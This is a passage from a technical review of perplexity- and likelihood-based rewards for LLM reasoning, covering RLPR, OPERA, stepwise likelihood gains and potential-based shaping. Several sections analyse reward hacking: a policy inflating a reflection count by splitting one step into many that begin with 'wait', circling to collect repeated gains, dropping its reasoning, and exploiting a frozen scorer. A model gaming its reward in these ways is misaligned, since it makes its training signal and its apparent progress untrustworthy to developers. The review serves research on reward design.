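The geometric mean, which is one divided by the perplexity, corrects for length, but one unexpected synonym still lowers it from 0.90 to 0.20, while the arithmetic mean falls only to 0.60. The last two rows use an example from *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), in which raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the product of the probabilities by five but hardly changes the arithmetic mean. *RLPR* uses the arithmetic mean as its reward for this reason.

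The arithmetic mean no longer equals an exact-match reward, and it can penalize a serious error as lightly as a synonym. If the reference answer is "The treaty was not ratified" and the reasoning reaches the opposite conclusion, the policy might give "not" a probability of 0.01 and the other four words 0.95 each. The arithmetic mean is then 0.76, higher than the score for the harmless synonym.

### RLPR's reward and results

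RLPR stands for Reinforcement Learning with Reference Probability Reward. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer, the training program swaps in the reference answer, and the reward $r$ is the mean probability of that answer's tokens. Some reference answers are easy to predict from the question alone. Yu and colleagues therefore compute a second score, $r'$, for the reference answer without any reasoning, and train on the difference, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

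$$\hat r = \min(1, \max(0,\; r - r'))$$

If four responses have $r$ values of 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, and $r'$ is 0.45, their rewards become 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0. The correction changes the group-relative advantages only through the cutoff at zero, which gives zero reward to all reasoning that is worse than no reasoning. Subtracting $r'$ from every response's reward wouldn't change the advantages by itself, because the algorithm already subtracts the group's mean. Yu and colleagues also drop questions whose responses all earn similar rewards, using a threshold that follows the average spread during training.

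They trained on 77,687 non-mathematical questions and tested the models on four general and three mathematical benchmarks. These are the average accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

| Training | General benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Rule checker | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General Reasoner (trained verifier model) | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

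The comparison with the rule checker is the best controlled, because Yu and colleagues ran the checker in the same setting as RLPR. RLPR's gain over it on the general benchmarks is a modest 1.4 points. The gain was also 1.4 points for a Gemma model and 4.1 for a Llama model. The VeriFree row comes from Yu and colleagues' rerun of the method, on a model for which Zhou and colleagues had released no results.

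The choice of mean affected the results more than any other choice tested. On TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, RLPR scored 55.4%. It scored 52.7% without the correction for the prompt, and 33.5% when the likelihood of the whole answer replaced the mean, which was below the untrained model's 41.4%.

Yu and colleagues also compared the reward with human judgement. They sampled eight responses per question, had annotators mark each one right or wrong, and kept 50 mathematical and 50 general questions with both right and wrong responses. They measured agreement by ROC-AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting half. On the general questions, the rule checker scored 0.61 and the verifier model 0.69. They report that the probability reward beat the verifier model by at least 20%, which means a score of at least about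 0.83 if the gain is relative, or 0.89 if it is in percentage points. On the mathematical questions, the rule checker scored 0.95 and the verifier model 0.92, and the probability reward beat the verifier model by at least 2%.

A rule checker gives only 0 or 1, so it produces many ties, which lower its ROC-AUC. It also rejects many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites recall of only 35% to 58% for such checkers on general-science questions. The annotators judged correctness on questions with definite answers, so RLPR's high agreement with them is no evidence that it can rank stories.

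### Giving some reasoning tokens more credit

VeriFree and RLPR give the same advantage to every token of the reasoning. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, vary it. Their basic reward is the summed log-likelihood of the reference answer. They then show the policy the question together with its answer and measure how probable each reasoning token becomes, compared with its probability under the reference policy, which sees only the question. A token that becomes much more probable counts as compatible with the answer. After normalising and clipping, each token has a weight $\omega_t$ between −1 and 1, and its advantage is

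$$A_t = A + \lambda\, |A|\, \omega_t$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response and $\lambda$ is less than 1. With $A = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, token advantages range from 0.4 to 1.2. They can't change sign, so the update never discourages a token in a response that did better than its group.

Piao and Park compared this method with two simpler rewards on the same training data, scoring all benchmarks by exact match:

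| Reward | Mathematics and science (7 benchmarks) | General (4 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Right or wrong | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Likelihood of reference answer | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| Likelihood with token weights | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The likelihood reward helped on general questions but made no difference on average in mathematics and science. Adding token weights raised the average there, but more than half of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the benchmark has 40 problems and that the rise came from four more correct answers.

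### When many different answers are good

All these results concern questions with a correct answer. For the homesickness prompt, the stored reference is the story about a student abroad and her watch. Suppose the reward is RLPR's and the story's tokens have a mean probability of 0.42 with no plan. A plan about a student who keeps checking the time at home raises this to 0.45, while the plans for the sailor and for the child with the bread each lower it to 0.40. The rewards are 0.03, 0 and 0. The quality of the sailor's story doesn't affect its plan's reward, because the training program scores only the stored text. Training therefore pushes the policy towards planning the stored story and, across many prompts, towards the subjects and phrasing that the stored stories share.

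Most tokens in a long reference answer are function words and ordinary phrasing, and these can outweigh the content. In a 500-token story, for example, ten tokens might carry the central idea. A plan that captures the idea raises those ten from a probability of 0.05 to 0.50, which adds 0.009 to the arithmetic mean. Another plan misses the idea but matches the story's tense and tone, raising the other 490 tokens from 0.50 to 0.52, which adds 0.020. The average log-likelihood favors the first plan, with a gain of 0.046 against 0.038, because it gives more weight to unlikely tokens. But a single synonym can sharply lower the average log-likelihood, so neither average solves both problems.

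Yu and colleagues argue that the arithmetic mean addresses the wording problem because it still gives a reasonable reward to a partly correct answer. They also avoided the hardest cases by having GPT-4.1 rate how much reasoning each candidate question required and discarding those with low ratings. They instructed the model to give low ratings to several kinds of question, including those too open-ended for anyone to rank the answers, such as "What would you do if you have four legs".

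Reasoning can also raise the score by stating the answer. For an exam question this does little harm, because the policy doesn't see the reference answer while it reasons and has to work it out or guess it. A lucky guess earns as much as a valid derivation, as it does with exact match. For a story, however, the policy may write a draft instead of a plan. Full sentences in the likely style of the reference make similar sentences easier to predict, for the same reason that a repeated sentence has a high likelihood. GeneralThinker's token weights could reinforce this, since the words of an answer are among those that become more probable once the model has seen the answer. This risk is inferred from how the rewards work. One test on long answers instead found that the policies almost stopped reasoning.

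### A test on instructions and proofs

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained two models with three billion parameters each, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. They used two sets of about 50,000 prompts with long reference answers. Alpaca contains general instructions, and NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs. They compared several likelihood rewards with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the reference answers without any reasoning. These are the results for the Qwen model on 1,000 held-out prompts from each set:

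| Training | Alpaca: perplexity | Alpaca: reasoning tokens | Proofs: perplexity | Proofs: reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 84 | 3.27 | 226 |
| Product of probabilities | 3.66 | 17 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 2.46 | 15 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Summed log-likelihood | 2.44 | 17 | 2.77 | 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 5 | 2.77 | 5 |

Perplexity here is that of the reference answer, and the token counts include about five tokens of formatting. The model learned nothing about proofs from VeriFree's reward, the product of the reference answer's token probabilities. A 300-token proof with a perplexity of 3.27 has a probability of about $10^{-154}$. The training algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so differences between rewards this small produce practically no update. On Alpaca, the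 same reward raised the Llama model's perplexity from 3.85 to 4.84.

The log-likelihood rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning, and did so by almost eliminating the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-likelihood for the reference answer, which would push a policy to write less. A stronger drift penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long but worsened the results. Training the model first to write the reference answers after some reasoning stabilised the length, but the final result still only matched supervised fine-tuning. They note that Tang and colleagues surpassed supervised fine-tuning on long answers with a related reward, after training for about ten times as long with larger batches.

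The measure used in this test was close to the training reward, and no person rated the responses, so the test can't show whether the answers improved. It does show that reasoning brought no benefit even on the measure that training was meant to improve.

On short answers, the logarithm also has the side effect of favouring reasoning that hedges. Suppose one style of reasoning always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, while another gives it 0.9 half of the time and 0.1 otherwise. Both average 0.5, but the average log-probability is −0.69 for the first and −1.20 for the second, so a log reward favours the first. On the MATH benchmark, the Qwen model trained on the log reward answered 56.8% of problems correctly when it always chose its most probable token, against 55.9% after training on right-or-wrong rewards. When tokens were instead drawn at random from the model's probabilities,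 accuracy was 44.2% with the log reward and 55.4% with right-or-wrong rewards.

### A test on novel chapters

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel, and people rated the results. They took 30 books published in or after 2024 and trained on 22 of them, with 1,004 chapters. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of events so far, descriptions of the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model uses the plan to write the chapter.

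The reward depends on how much the plan lowers the frozen model's perplexity on the chapter that the author actually published:

$$I = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with plan}}{\text{perplexity without plan}}\right)$$

The reward is 0 for an improvement $I$ below 0.05%, 0.5 for 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. If a plan lowers perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8, the improvement is 1.7% and the reward is 0.9. Before training, the average plan made the published chapter slightly harder to predict, with an improvement of −0.06%.

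This design removes one likely cause of the vanishing reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' updates also trained the policy directly on the reference answers, so perplexity could fall without any reasoning. Gurung and Lapata keep the chapter-writing model fixed, so only a better plan can raise the reward. The synopsis also narrows the task, because every plan has to lead to roughly the same events as the published chapter.

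Gurung and Lapata recruited people who work in creative writing to compare pairs of chapters, with 20 pairs for each comparison. These are the estimated chances that a reader prefers the chapter from the trained planner, in per cent:

| Compared with | Overall | Creativity | Plot | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5 | 81.2 | 52.9 | 46.7 |
| Plan from the untrained model | 64.7 | 70.6 | 62.5 | 61.5 |
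| Supervised fine-tuning on chapters | 90.0 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

The second row isolates the effect of the reward, but the evidence is weak. A 64.7% win rate would correspond to 11 wins in 17 decided pairs, and a fair coin would do at least that well about one time in six. Much of the large win over supervised fine-tuning is because the fine-tuned model often repeated itself. Training helped the smaller Qwen2.5-3B less, and readers preferred the untrained planner for creativity and language.

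Gurung and Lapata acknowledge that their reward assumes that a plan that makes the published chapter more likely will also produce a better new chapter. To test this, they compared perplexity improvement with readers' choices in 60 judgements and found a rank correlation of 0.33. That is better than chance, but many plans with a higher reward led to the chapter that readers liked less.

The trained plans moved the chapters only slightly closer to the authors' wording. The share of a generated chapter's words that also occur in the same order in the published one rose from 0.282 with untrained plans to 0.306 with trained ones. Vocabulary stayed about as varied as before. The average perplexity improvement after training was small, ranging from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction, so even a useful plan left most of the author's word choices as hard to predict as before.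 In early trials, readers almost always preferred the published chapter to anything the models wrote.

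## Scoring each reasoning step by the change in perplexity

Gurung and Lapata's reward gives a single score to a whole plan, so a good idea in a poor plan gets the same score as the rest of the plan. But the quality of individual steps can differ from that of the whole. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a correct final answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with an incorrect answer were right.

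Likelihood offers a cheap way to tell steps apart. For a reference answer of $N$ tokens, let $\ell_k$ be its average log-likelihood given the prompt and the first $k$ reasoning steps. The score of step $k$ is the change it causes:

$$\Delta_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$$

This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the perplexity before the step to the perplexity after it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, build a training reward from this quantity. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to decide which steps of a long solution to penalize for length. Using the summed log-likelihood instead would multiply every score by $N$. That would give more weight to prompts with long reference answers, but it wouldn't change which steps in a trace get positive scores.

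### A four-step plan

For the homesickness prompt, suppose the reference answer is again the story about a student abroad and her watch. The policy writes a plan of four lines:

| Step | Line of the plan | Perplexity of stored story | Average log-likelihood | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no plan yet) | 4.00 | −1.386 | – |
| 1 | The main character is a student living abroad. | 3.60 | −1.281 | +0.105 |
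| 2 | Wait, a retired sailor who misses the noise of an engine might be fresher. | 3.75 | −1.322 | −0.041 |
| 3 | But the student could keep her watch on the time at home. | 3.30 | −1.194 | +0.128 |
| 4 | In the last scene she decides whether to reset it. | 3.24 | −1.176 | +0.018 |

The four scores add up to 0.210, which is the gain from the whole plan. Each score measures how much a line raises the probability that the current policy assigns to one particular text. A line can raise that probability without being true, original or necessary.

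Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid step can earn credit by raising the likelihood of the correct answer. In one of their example problems, Justin has 14 dogs, Rico has 10 more than Justin, and Camden has three quarters as many as Rico. The task is to find how many legs Camden's dogs have. Camden has 18 dogs with four legs each, so the answer is 72. A policy might instead write that Camden has 24 dogs with three legs each, which also gives 72. Both the number of dogs and the number of legs per dog are wrong, but this step would probably raise the likelihood of the correct answer just as much because it ends in the right number.

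Originality can even lower the score. The sailor in step 2 might make a better story than the student, but he makes the stored story less likely. An unnecessary line can also score well just by repeating a few words from the stored story, even though the plan would be the same without it.

### Detours, early answers and a changing scorer

Step 2 may also have helped in a way its score doesn't reflect. The line about the sailor's engine may have led the policy to look for an equally concrete detail for the student, which became the watch. The score measures only a line's immediate effect, so step 2 receives −0.041 and the next line gets all the credit.

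Good reasoning often contains steps that don't make the answer easier to predict. In *ReCEval*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) measured how much each step of human-written deductive reasoning helped a trained model predict the answer. Every step had a positive gain in only 72.7% of the chains. When they added up the gains of each pair of consecutive steps, every pair had a positive total in 87.7% of the chains.

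An answer that appears early causes a different error. Suppose the policy gives 72 a probability of 0.05 before it reasons about the dogs, and its first line is "The answer is probably 72". If the probability rises to 0.90, that line scores 2.89. The lines that then work out the number may raise the probability to 0.95, which earns them a combined score of 0.05. If the same calculation had come first, it would have earned nearly all of the credit. In a plan for a story, a drafted opening sentence could take most of the credit in the same way.

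The third problem is that the policy used to compute perplexity is still being trained. After some hundreds of updates, it may assign a higher probability to a story about a watch from the prompt alone. The stored story's perplexity could then be 3.00 before step 3 and 2.95 after it, which would lower that step's score from 0.128 to 0.017 even though the plan is unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that the same partial solution can receive a different score later in training. A frozen scoring model, such as the one Gurung and Lapata used, avoids this, but a policy can learn to exploit a frozen scorer, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' confidence reward.

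### Comparisons with human labels

The most direct test of step scores comes from Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*. They used PRM800K, a dataset in which annotators labelled each step of a model's mathematics solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. A neutral step is ambiguous, for example technically valid but unhelpful. Ton and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the reference answer from a partial solution, and then measured how much each step changed the answer's log-likelihood:

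| Annotators' label | Mean change in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.168 |
| Incorrect | 0.058 |
| Neutral | −0.011 |

Correct steps scored highest, but incorrect steps also raised the likelihood on average and scored better than neutral ones. Ton and colleagues then classified a step as incorrect if its score was below a threshold. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps, this rule classified 74% of steps correctly. It caught 84% of the incorrect steps but also flagged 37% of the correct ones. The score is therefore informative about correctness, but a reward based on it would often penalize correct steps.

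Prasad and colleagues compared a similar measure with human annotations of whole solutions to school mathematics problems. They scored each solution by its least informative step and measured agreement with Somers' D, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. The measure agreed more closely with annotations of redundant content (0.55) than with those of overall quality (0.30).

Wang and colleagues used the policy's success rate as the standard instead of human labels. They took 225 unfinished solutions to school mathematics problems, had the model complete each one 32 times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. The rank correlation with this success rate was 0.62 for the likelihood of the reference answer, but only 0.25 for a step's relative position in the solution. This supports $\ell_k$ as a measure of how promising a partial solution is. The comparison doesn't test the change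 from one step to the next, which is noisier because it is a difference between two measurements.

Their training results fit this picture. These are the average accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, from single runs:

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.1 |
| Likelihood of the answer after all the reasoning | 60.5 |
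| Gains in likelihood over the steps | 63.0 |
| Right or wrong final answer | 63.9 |
| Gains combined with right or wrong | 65.1 |

All the trained versions except that in the second row also received a reward for correct formatting, and the combined version included some direct training on correct solutions. Gains counted only when the likelihood passed its previous highest value. Rewarding gains worked better than rewarding the final likelihood, but it wasn't a substitute for checking the answer. The method as tested gives the total gain to all the reasoning tokens together. A variant that divided the gain among individual steps did no better, scoring 64.4 against 64.9 for the matching version without direct training.

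No one appears to have run a comparable test for stories or advice, which would compare people's ratings of each step of a plan with the likelihood gains.

### How OPERA rewards a piece of writing

The most developed attempt to apply step scores to open-ended writing is OPERA (Objective Perplexity-based Reflective Alignment), a method from June 2026. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (*OPERA*, 2026) wanted to remove language-model judges from the reward because these judges are biased towards certain styles and positions. They first checked whether better reasoning leads to better writing. When they put the reasoning of three stronger models into Qwen3-8B's prompt, its score on a creative writing benchmark rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8.

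The reward has two parts. The first concerns reflection, meaning steps in which the policy reconsiders what it has written so far. The program recognises them by words and phrases from a fixed list, such as "wait", "but" and "let me think". It counts the steps that contain one of these and also raise the log-likelihood of the reference response. If there are $n$ such steps, the reflection reward is

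$$R_{\text{self}} = \tanh\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)$$

The tanh function rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, so the reward is 0.46 for one productive reflection, 0.76 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.99 for five. Jiang and colleagues chose it to discourage long, redundant reasoning. They ignore the size of each increase so that the policy can't gain reward from local fluctuations in likelihood, but this means that a reflection that barely helps counts as much as one that transforms the plan. The count can also grow when the policy goes back and forth.

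In the homesickness plan, steps 2 and 3 contain reflection words. Of these, only step 3 makes the stored story more likely, so $n = 1$ and the reflection reward is 0.46. Steps 1 and 4 also make the story more likely, but they add nothing to the reward because they contain no word from the list. Jiang and colleagues argue that without this condition, an increase might reflect ordinary text generation instead of self-correction. But writing "wait" is only weak evidence of self-correction, since a policy can learn to put the word in front of a step it would have written anyway.

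The second part of the reward ranks whole responses. For each one, the program computes $\log p(a \mid x, z, y)$, the log-likelihood of the reference response $a$ given the prompt $x$, the reasoning $z$ and the policy's own finished response $y$. The reward is the share of the other responses in the group with a lower value. Among four stories that bring the stored story's perplexity to 3.2, 3.3, 3.5 and 3.9, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Ranking removes the effect of how hard each prompt's reference is to predict, but it also makes a tiny difference in perplexity count as much as a large one. All the comparisons within a prompt use the same reference, so neither part of the reward depends on whether the log-likelihood is summed or averaged.

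The total for a writing task is

$$R = 0.3\, R_{\text{rank}} + 0.7\, R_{\text{self}}$$

With these weights, one productive reflection can count for more than the story's rank. A story that ranks last in its group but contains one productive reflection receives 0.32, while a story that ranks first but contains none receives 0.30. Rank matters more once a story has several reflections. A fifth productive reflection adds about 0.016, while moving up one place in a group of 16 adds 0.02.

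*R2-Write* (2026), another method for open-ended writing, ties the reward for reasoning more closely to the reward for the final response. A language model picks out the passages in which the policy notices a problem and proposes a solution, and the reward for these passages counts only if the final response also earns a positive reward. This avoids rewarding good reflection when the final text is bad, but the method again relies on a language model for scoring.

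OPERA replaces the judge in the reward, but it still needs a reference response for every writing prompt, so a good story on another subject would rank low. A judge still helped choose the prompts by scoring the model's responses against the references from 0 to 5. Jiang and colleagues kept the 1,165 writing prompts with scores of 2 to 3 and added 509 mathematics problems with an exact-match reward.

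### Training traces with the lowest perplexity

Before reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 20,000 reasoning traces written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Each time the larger model produced a reflection word, it generated several candidate continuations. They kept the one that gave the lowest perplexity for the whole text so far, including the prompt.

Unlike the reward, this perplexity is computed on the larger model's own text, without a reference response. Jiang and colleagues describe the most probable continuation as the most logically consistent one. But the studies of decoding found that the most probable text is often bland or repetitive. A conventional second thought will also usually have a lower perplexity than an inventive one. Jiang and colleagues report that the process lowered perplexity and lengthened the traces, which they take as a sign of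 more detailed reasoning, but repetition would have the same two effects.

The selection did improve the results of fine-tuning. Here are the scores of Qwen3-8B on two writing benchmarks, before any reinforcement learning:

| Fine-tuning data | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.25 | 75.08 |
| Traces selected by lowest perplexity | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Selection only at the first five reflection words | 69.84 | 70.78 |
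| Traces without selection | 67.77 | 70.55 |
| Traces selected by a judge | 65.79 | 72.12 |
| Public datasets without the new traces | 28.64 | 60.68 |

Traces selected by perplexity beat judge-selected ones on both benchmarks and on the text completion part of a third, HelloBench. On HelloBench's other part, which tests writing to a set style or structure, the judge-selected traces scored higher, 43.76 to 41.96. The judge's prompt also suited a mathematics problem better than a story. The judge had to pick the step that was most relevant, coherent and effective in leading to "a correct and complete solution", and the prompt didn't mention style or originality.

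Part of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the traces. Without OPERA, Qwen3-32B scores 73.09 on Creative Writing V3 and 79.31 on WritingBench. After the full training, Qwen3-8B scores slightly lower on both, at 72.89 and 78.19. When Jiang and colleagues applied OPERA to Qwen3-32B, its Creative Writing V3 score rose to 76.20, but its WritingBench score fell to 78.95.

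### What reinforcement learning added

The reinforcement learning stage was short, with one pass over the prompts in 26 updates. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, including the variants in which Jiang and colleagues removed or replaced a component:

| Training | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.77 | 37.12 | 65.25 | 75.08 |
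| Fine-tuning only | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Full OPERA | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |
| Without group ranking | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
| Without reflection count | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Without fine-tuning first | 35.35 | 36.10 | 67.20 | 76.08 |
| Mathematics problems only | 36.04 | 42.47 | 69.69 | 77.91 |
| Rubric reward from a judge | 32.52 | 45.06 | 71.47 | 76.40 |

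The full method improved on the untrained model on every benchmark, raising the score on AlignBench's writing tasks from 6.64 to 7.13 and accuracy on MATH500 from 95.6% to 96.2%. On Creative Writing V3, however, fine-tuning accounts for 6.67 of the 7.64 points gained. Reinforcement learning added the other 0.97, which is less than the spread reported for the score after fine-tuning (±2.25) or after the full method (±1.75). The paper calls these spreads standard deviations in one table and variances in another.

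The largest gain from reinforcement learning was 7.83 points on HelloBench generation, but Jiang and colleagues rescale HelloBench scores in a way that multiplies every difference by four, so the gain is about two points on the original scale of 0 to 100. The reported spreads are around ten rescaled points. The gain also almost disappeared when they trained on writing prompts alone (a score of 42.50) or on mathematics alone (42.47).

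Training on mathematics alone, with no perplexity reward, raised the WritingBench score from 76.63 to 77.91, most of the way to the full method's 78.19. It lowered the Creative Writing V3 score to 69.69, so the perplexity reward may have helped there by preventing a loss.

Without the group ranking, the reward for writing consists only of the reflection count, the part based on step scores. The model's score on Creative Writing V3 then falls from 72.89 to 68.56, below the 71.92 it had reached before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the count encourages superficial overthinking unless the ranking ties the reward to the result. Training with the ranking alone also left the model slightly below its starting score on this benchmark.

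Training the base model directly, without fine-tuning first, gives much lower scores than the full method. The paper describes this as a collapse in performance, which is too strong. Compared with the untrained model, Creative Writing V3 and WritingBench scores still rose by 1.95 and 1.00 points, and the two HelloBench scores fell by about a point or less.

The rubric reward did worse than OPERA on all four measures, though by only 1.42 points on Creative Writing V3. To compute this reward, a judge compared each text with the reference response and scored it on instruction following, structure, vocabulary and use of background information. Because the judge applied the same four criteria to every writing task, the comparison is weak evidence about rubrics written for a particular prompt.

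OPERA made a larger difference to a weaker model. Llama3.1-8B rose from 37.79 to 67.09 on Creative Writing V3, though fine-tuning alone had already brought it to 63.21. A comparison with the much larger Llama3.1-70B is unreliable because its reported scores are within 0.01 of Llama3.1-8B's.

### Does perplexity track quality?

In a separate test to support their reward, Jiang and colleagues produced eight reasoning traces for each of 50 writing prompts from AlignBench. They ranked the traces by the likelihood of an expert reference response and again by scores from GPT-4o. The average rank correlation was 0.54 by Kendall's measure and 0.58 by Spearman's. If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.54 means that the two rankings agree on about 77% of pairs of traces.

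That is well above chance, but GPT-4o is itself a language-model judge, the kind of scorer that OPERA is meant to replace. If GPT-4o and the scoring model both favour conventional text, they will agree whether or not readers would. The test also doesn't evaluate individual steps, and it differs from the training reward, which includes the finished response as well as the reasoning.

The benchmark results have the same weakness. GPT-4o scored AlignBench and HelloBench, Claude 3.7 scored WritingBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 together scored Creative Writing V3. Only MATH500 has answers that a program can check. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may be biased but defend them as the most scalable option. Their results show that training on perplexity can raise judges' scores, mostly through fine-tuning. However, no human readers rated the texts, whereas readers did rate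 them in Gurung and Lapata's test on novel chapters.

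## How rewards added up over steps can be gamed

Even when a training program measures every step correctly, the way it adds up the step scores can reward a policy for making no progress. Suppose the average log-likelihood of the reference answer is −2 before any reasoning and then alternates between −1 and −2 over five steps:

| Step | Log-likelihood after the step | Signed change | Positive changes only | Number of rises |
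|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | – | – | – |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | +1 | 3 | 3 |

The signed changes add up to 1, the difference between the end and the start. The positive changes alone add up to 3, but a policy that reached −1 in one step and stopped there would receive only 1 for the same progress. Each further drop and recovery adds another 1 to the sum of positive changes. For example, one line of the homesickness plan might replace the student with a retired sailor, and the next might bring the student back.

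Counting the steps that raise the log-likelihood has the same weakness, and it also rewards a policy for splitting the same gain into smaller steps. One step that raises the log-likelihood by 1.0 gives a count of 1, while ten steps that raise it by 0.1 each give a count of 10. The signed and positive sums are 1.0 in both cases.

OPERA's reflection reward is a count of this kind, capped by a tanh function. The cap leaves almost no reward for endless repetition, since all reflections after the fifth add less than 0.014 in total. But the first few still add a lot, so a policy that cuts one useful reflection into five, each beginning with "wait", more than doubles this part of its reward without improving the plan.

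Normalizing rewards within a group can also magnify the small differences that remain above the cap. Suppose four stories have 5, 6, 8 and 10 productive reflections and the count is the only reward. Their rewards are nearly equal, at 0.9866, 0.9951, 0.9993 and 0.9999. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation of about 0.005 gives advantages of −1.6, 0.0, +0.8 and +0.9, which are as large as those for stories with obvious differences.

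OPERA's ranking of whole responses prevents most of this. In a group of 16 responses without ties, the ranking alone gives the rewards a standard deviation of about 0.09 after weighting, so going from five to ten reflections changes the advantage by only about 0.1. The magnification may partly explain why scores fell when Jiang and colleagues removed the ranking.

### The circling bicycle and potential-based shaping

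Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In early trials they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the remedy. If half a lap brings the bicycle 40 metres closer and the other half takes it 40 metres away, a reward of 1 per metre of approach gives 40 for every lap.

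The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied shaping, which means adding rewards to a task's own reward to guide learning. Their additional reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, such as the negative distance to the goal. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so later rewards count for less unless $\gamma = 1$.

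Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\, \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum adds each intermediate state's potential when the policy enters the state and subtracts it when the policy leaves, so the two terms cancel (the sum "telescopes"). The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't depend on what the policy does. If every end state has a potential of 0, the additions therefore change every policy's return by the same constant, and the best policy stays the same.

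The result depends on using the right discount. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the potential rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0. Plain differences give rewards of +1 and −1, whose discounted sum is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the loop still earns a small reward. The formula above gives 0.9 and −1, whose discounted sum is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal. Ruling this out requires knowing more about the environment.

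Signed changes in log-likelihood have the required form, with $\Phi(s_k) = \ell_k$ and $\gamma = 1$, so a policy can't gain reward by lowering the likelihood and then restoring it. But these rewards don't meet the condition on end states, because finished responses differ in their final log-likelihood $\ell_K$. The total reward, $\ell_K - \ell_0$, is higher for responses that end with the reference answer more likely, which changes which policy is best.

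A developer could restore the condition by subtracting $\ell_K$ at the end. The total would then be $-\ell_0$ for every response to the prompt, so it would provide no learning signal to an algorithm that gives each response a single group-relative advantage. The added rewards could still speed up learning in an algorithm that computes a separate return for each step, if the task also has its own reward. A story-writing model trained only on likelihood gains has no such reward, so it has no original objective to which the theorem could apply.

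### Credit only for new records

Stepwise Marginal Information Gain (MIG), the method of Wang and colleagues that rewards gains in the reference answer's likelihood, deals with circling in another way. It keeps a record $h_k$ of the highest average log-likelihood so far and rewards a step only for exceeding it:

$$h_0 = \ell_0, \qquad h_k = \max(h_{k-1}, \ell_k), \qquad g_k = \max(0,\ \ell_k - h_{k-1})$$

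If a step sets a new record, the record rises by exactly $g_k$. Otherwise the record stays the same and $g_k$ is 0. In both cases $g_k = h_k - h_{k-1}$, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k = h_K - h_0 = \max_{0 \le j \le K} \ell_j - \ell_0$$

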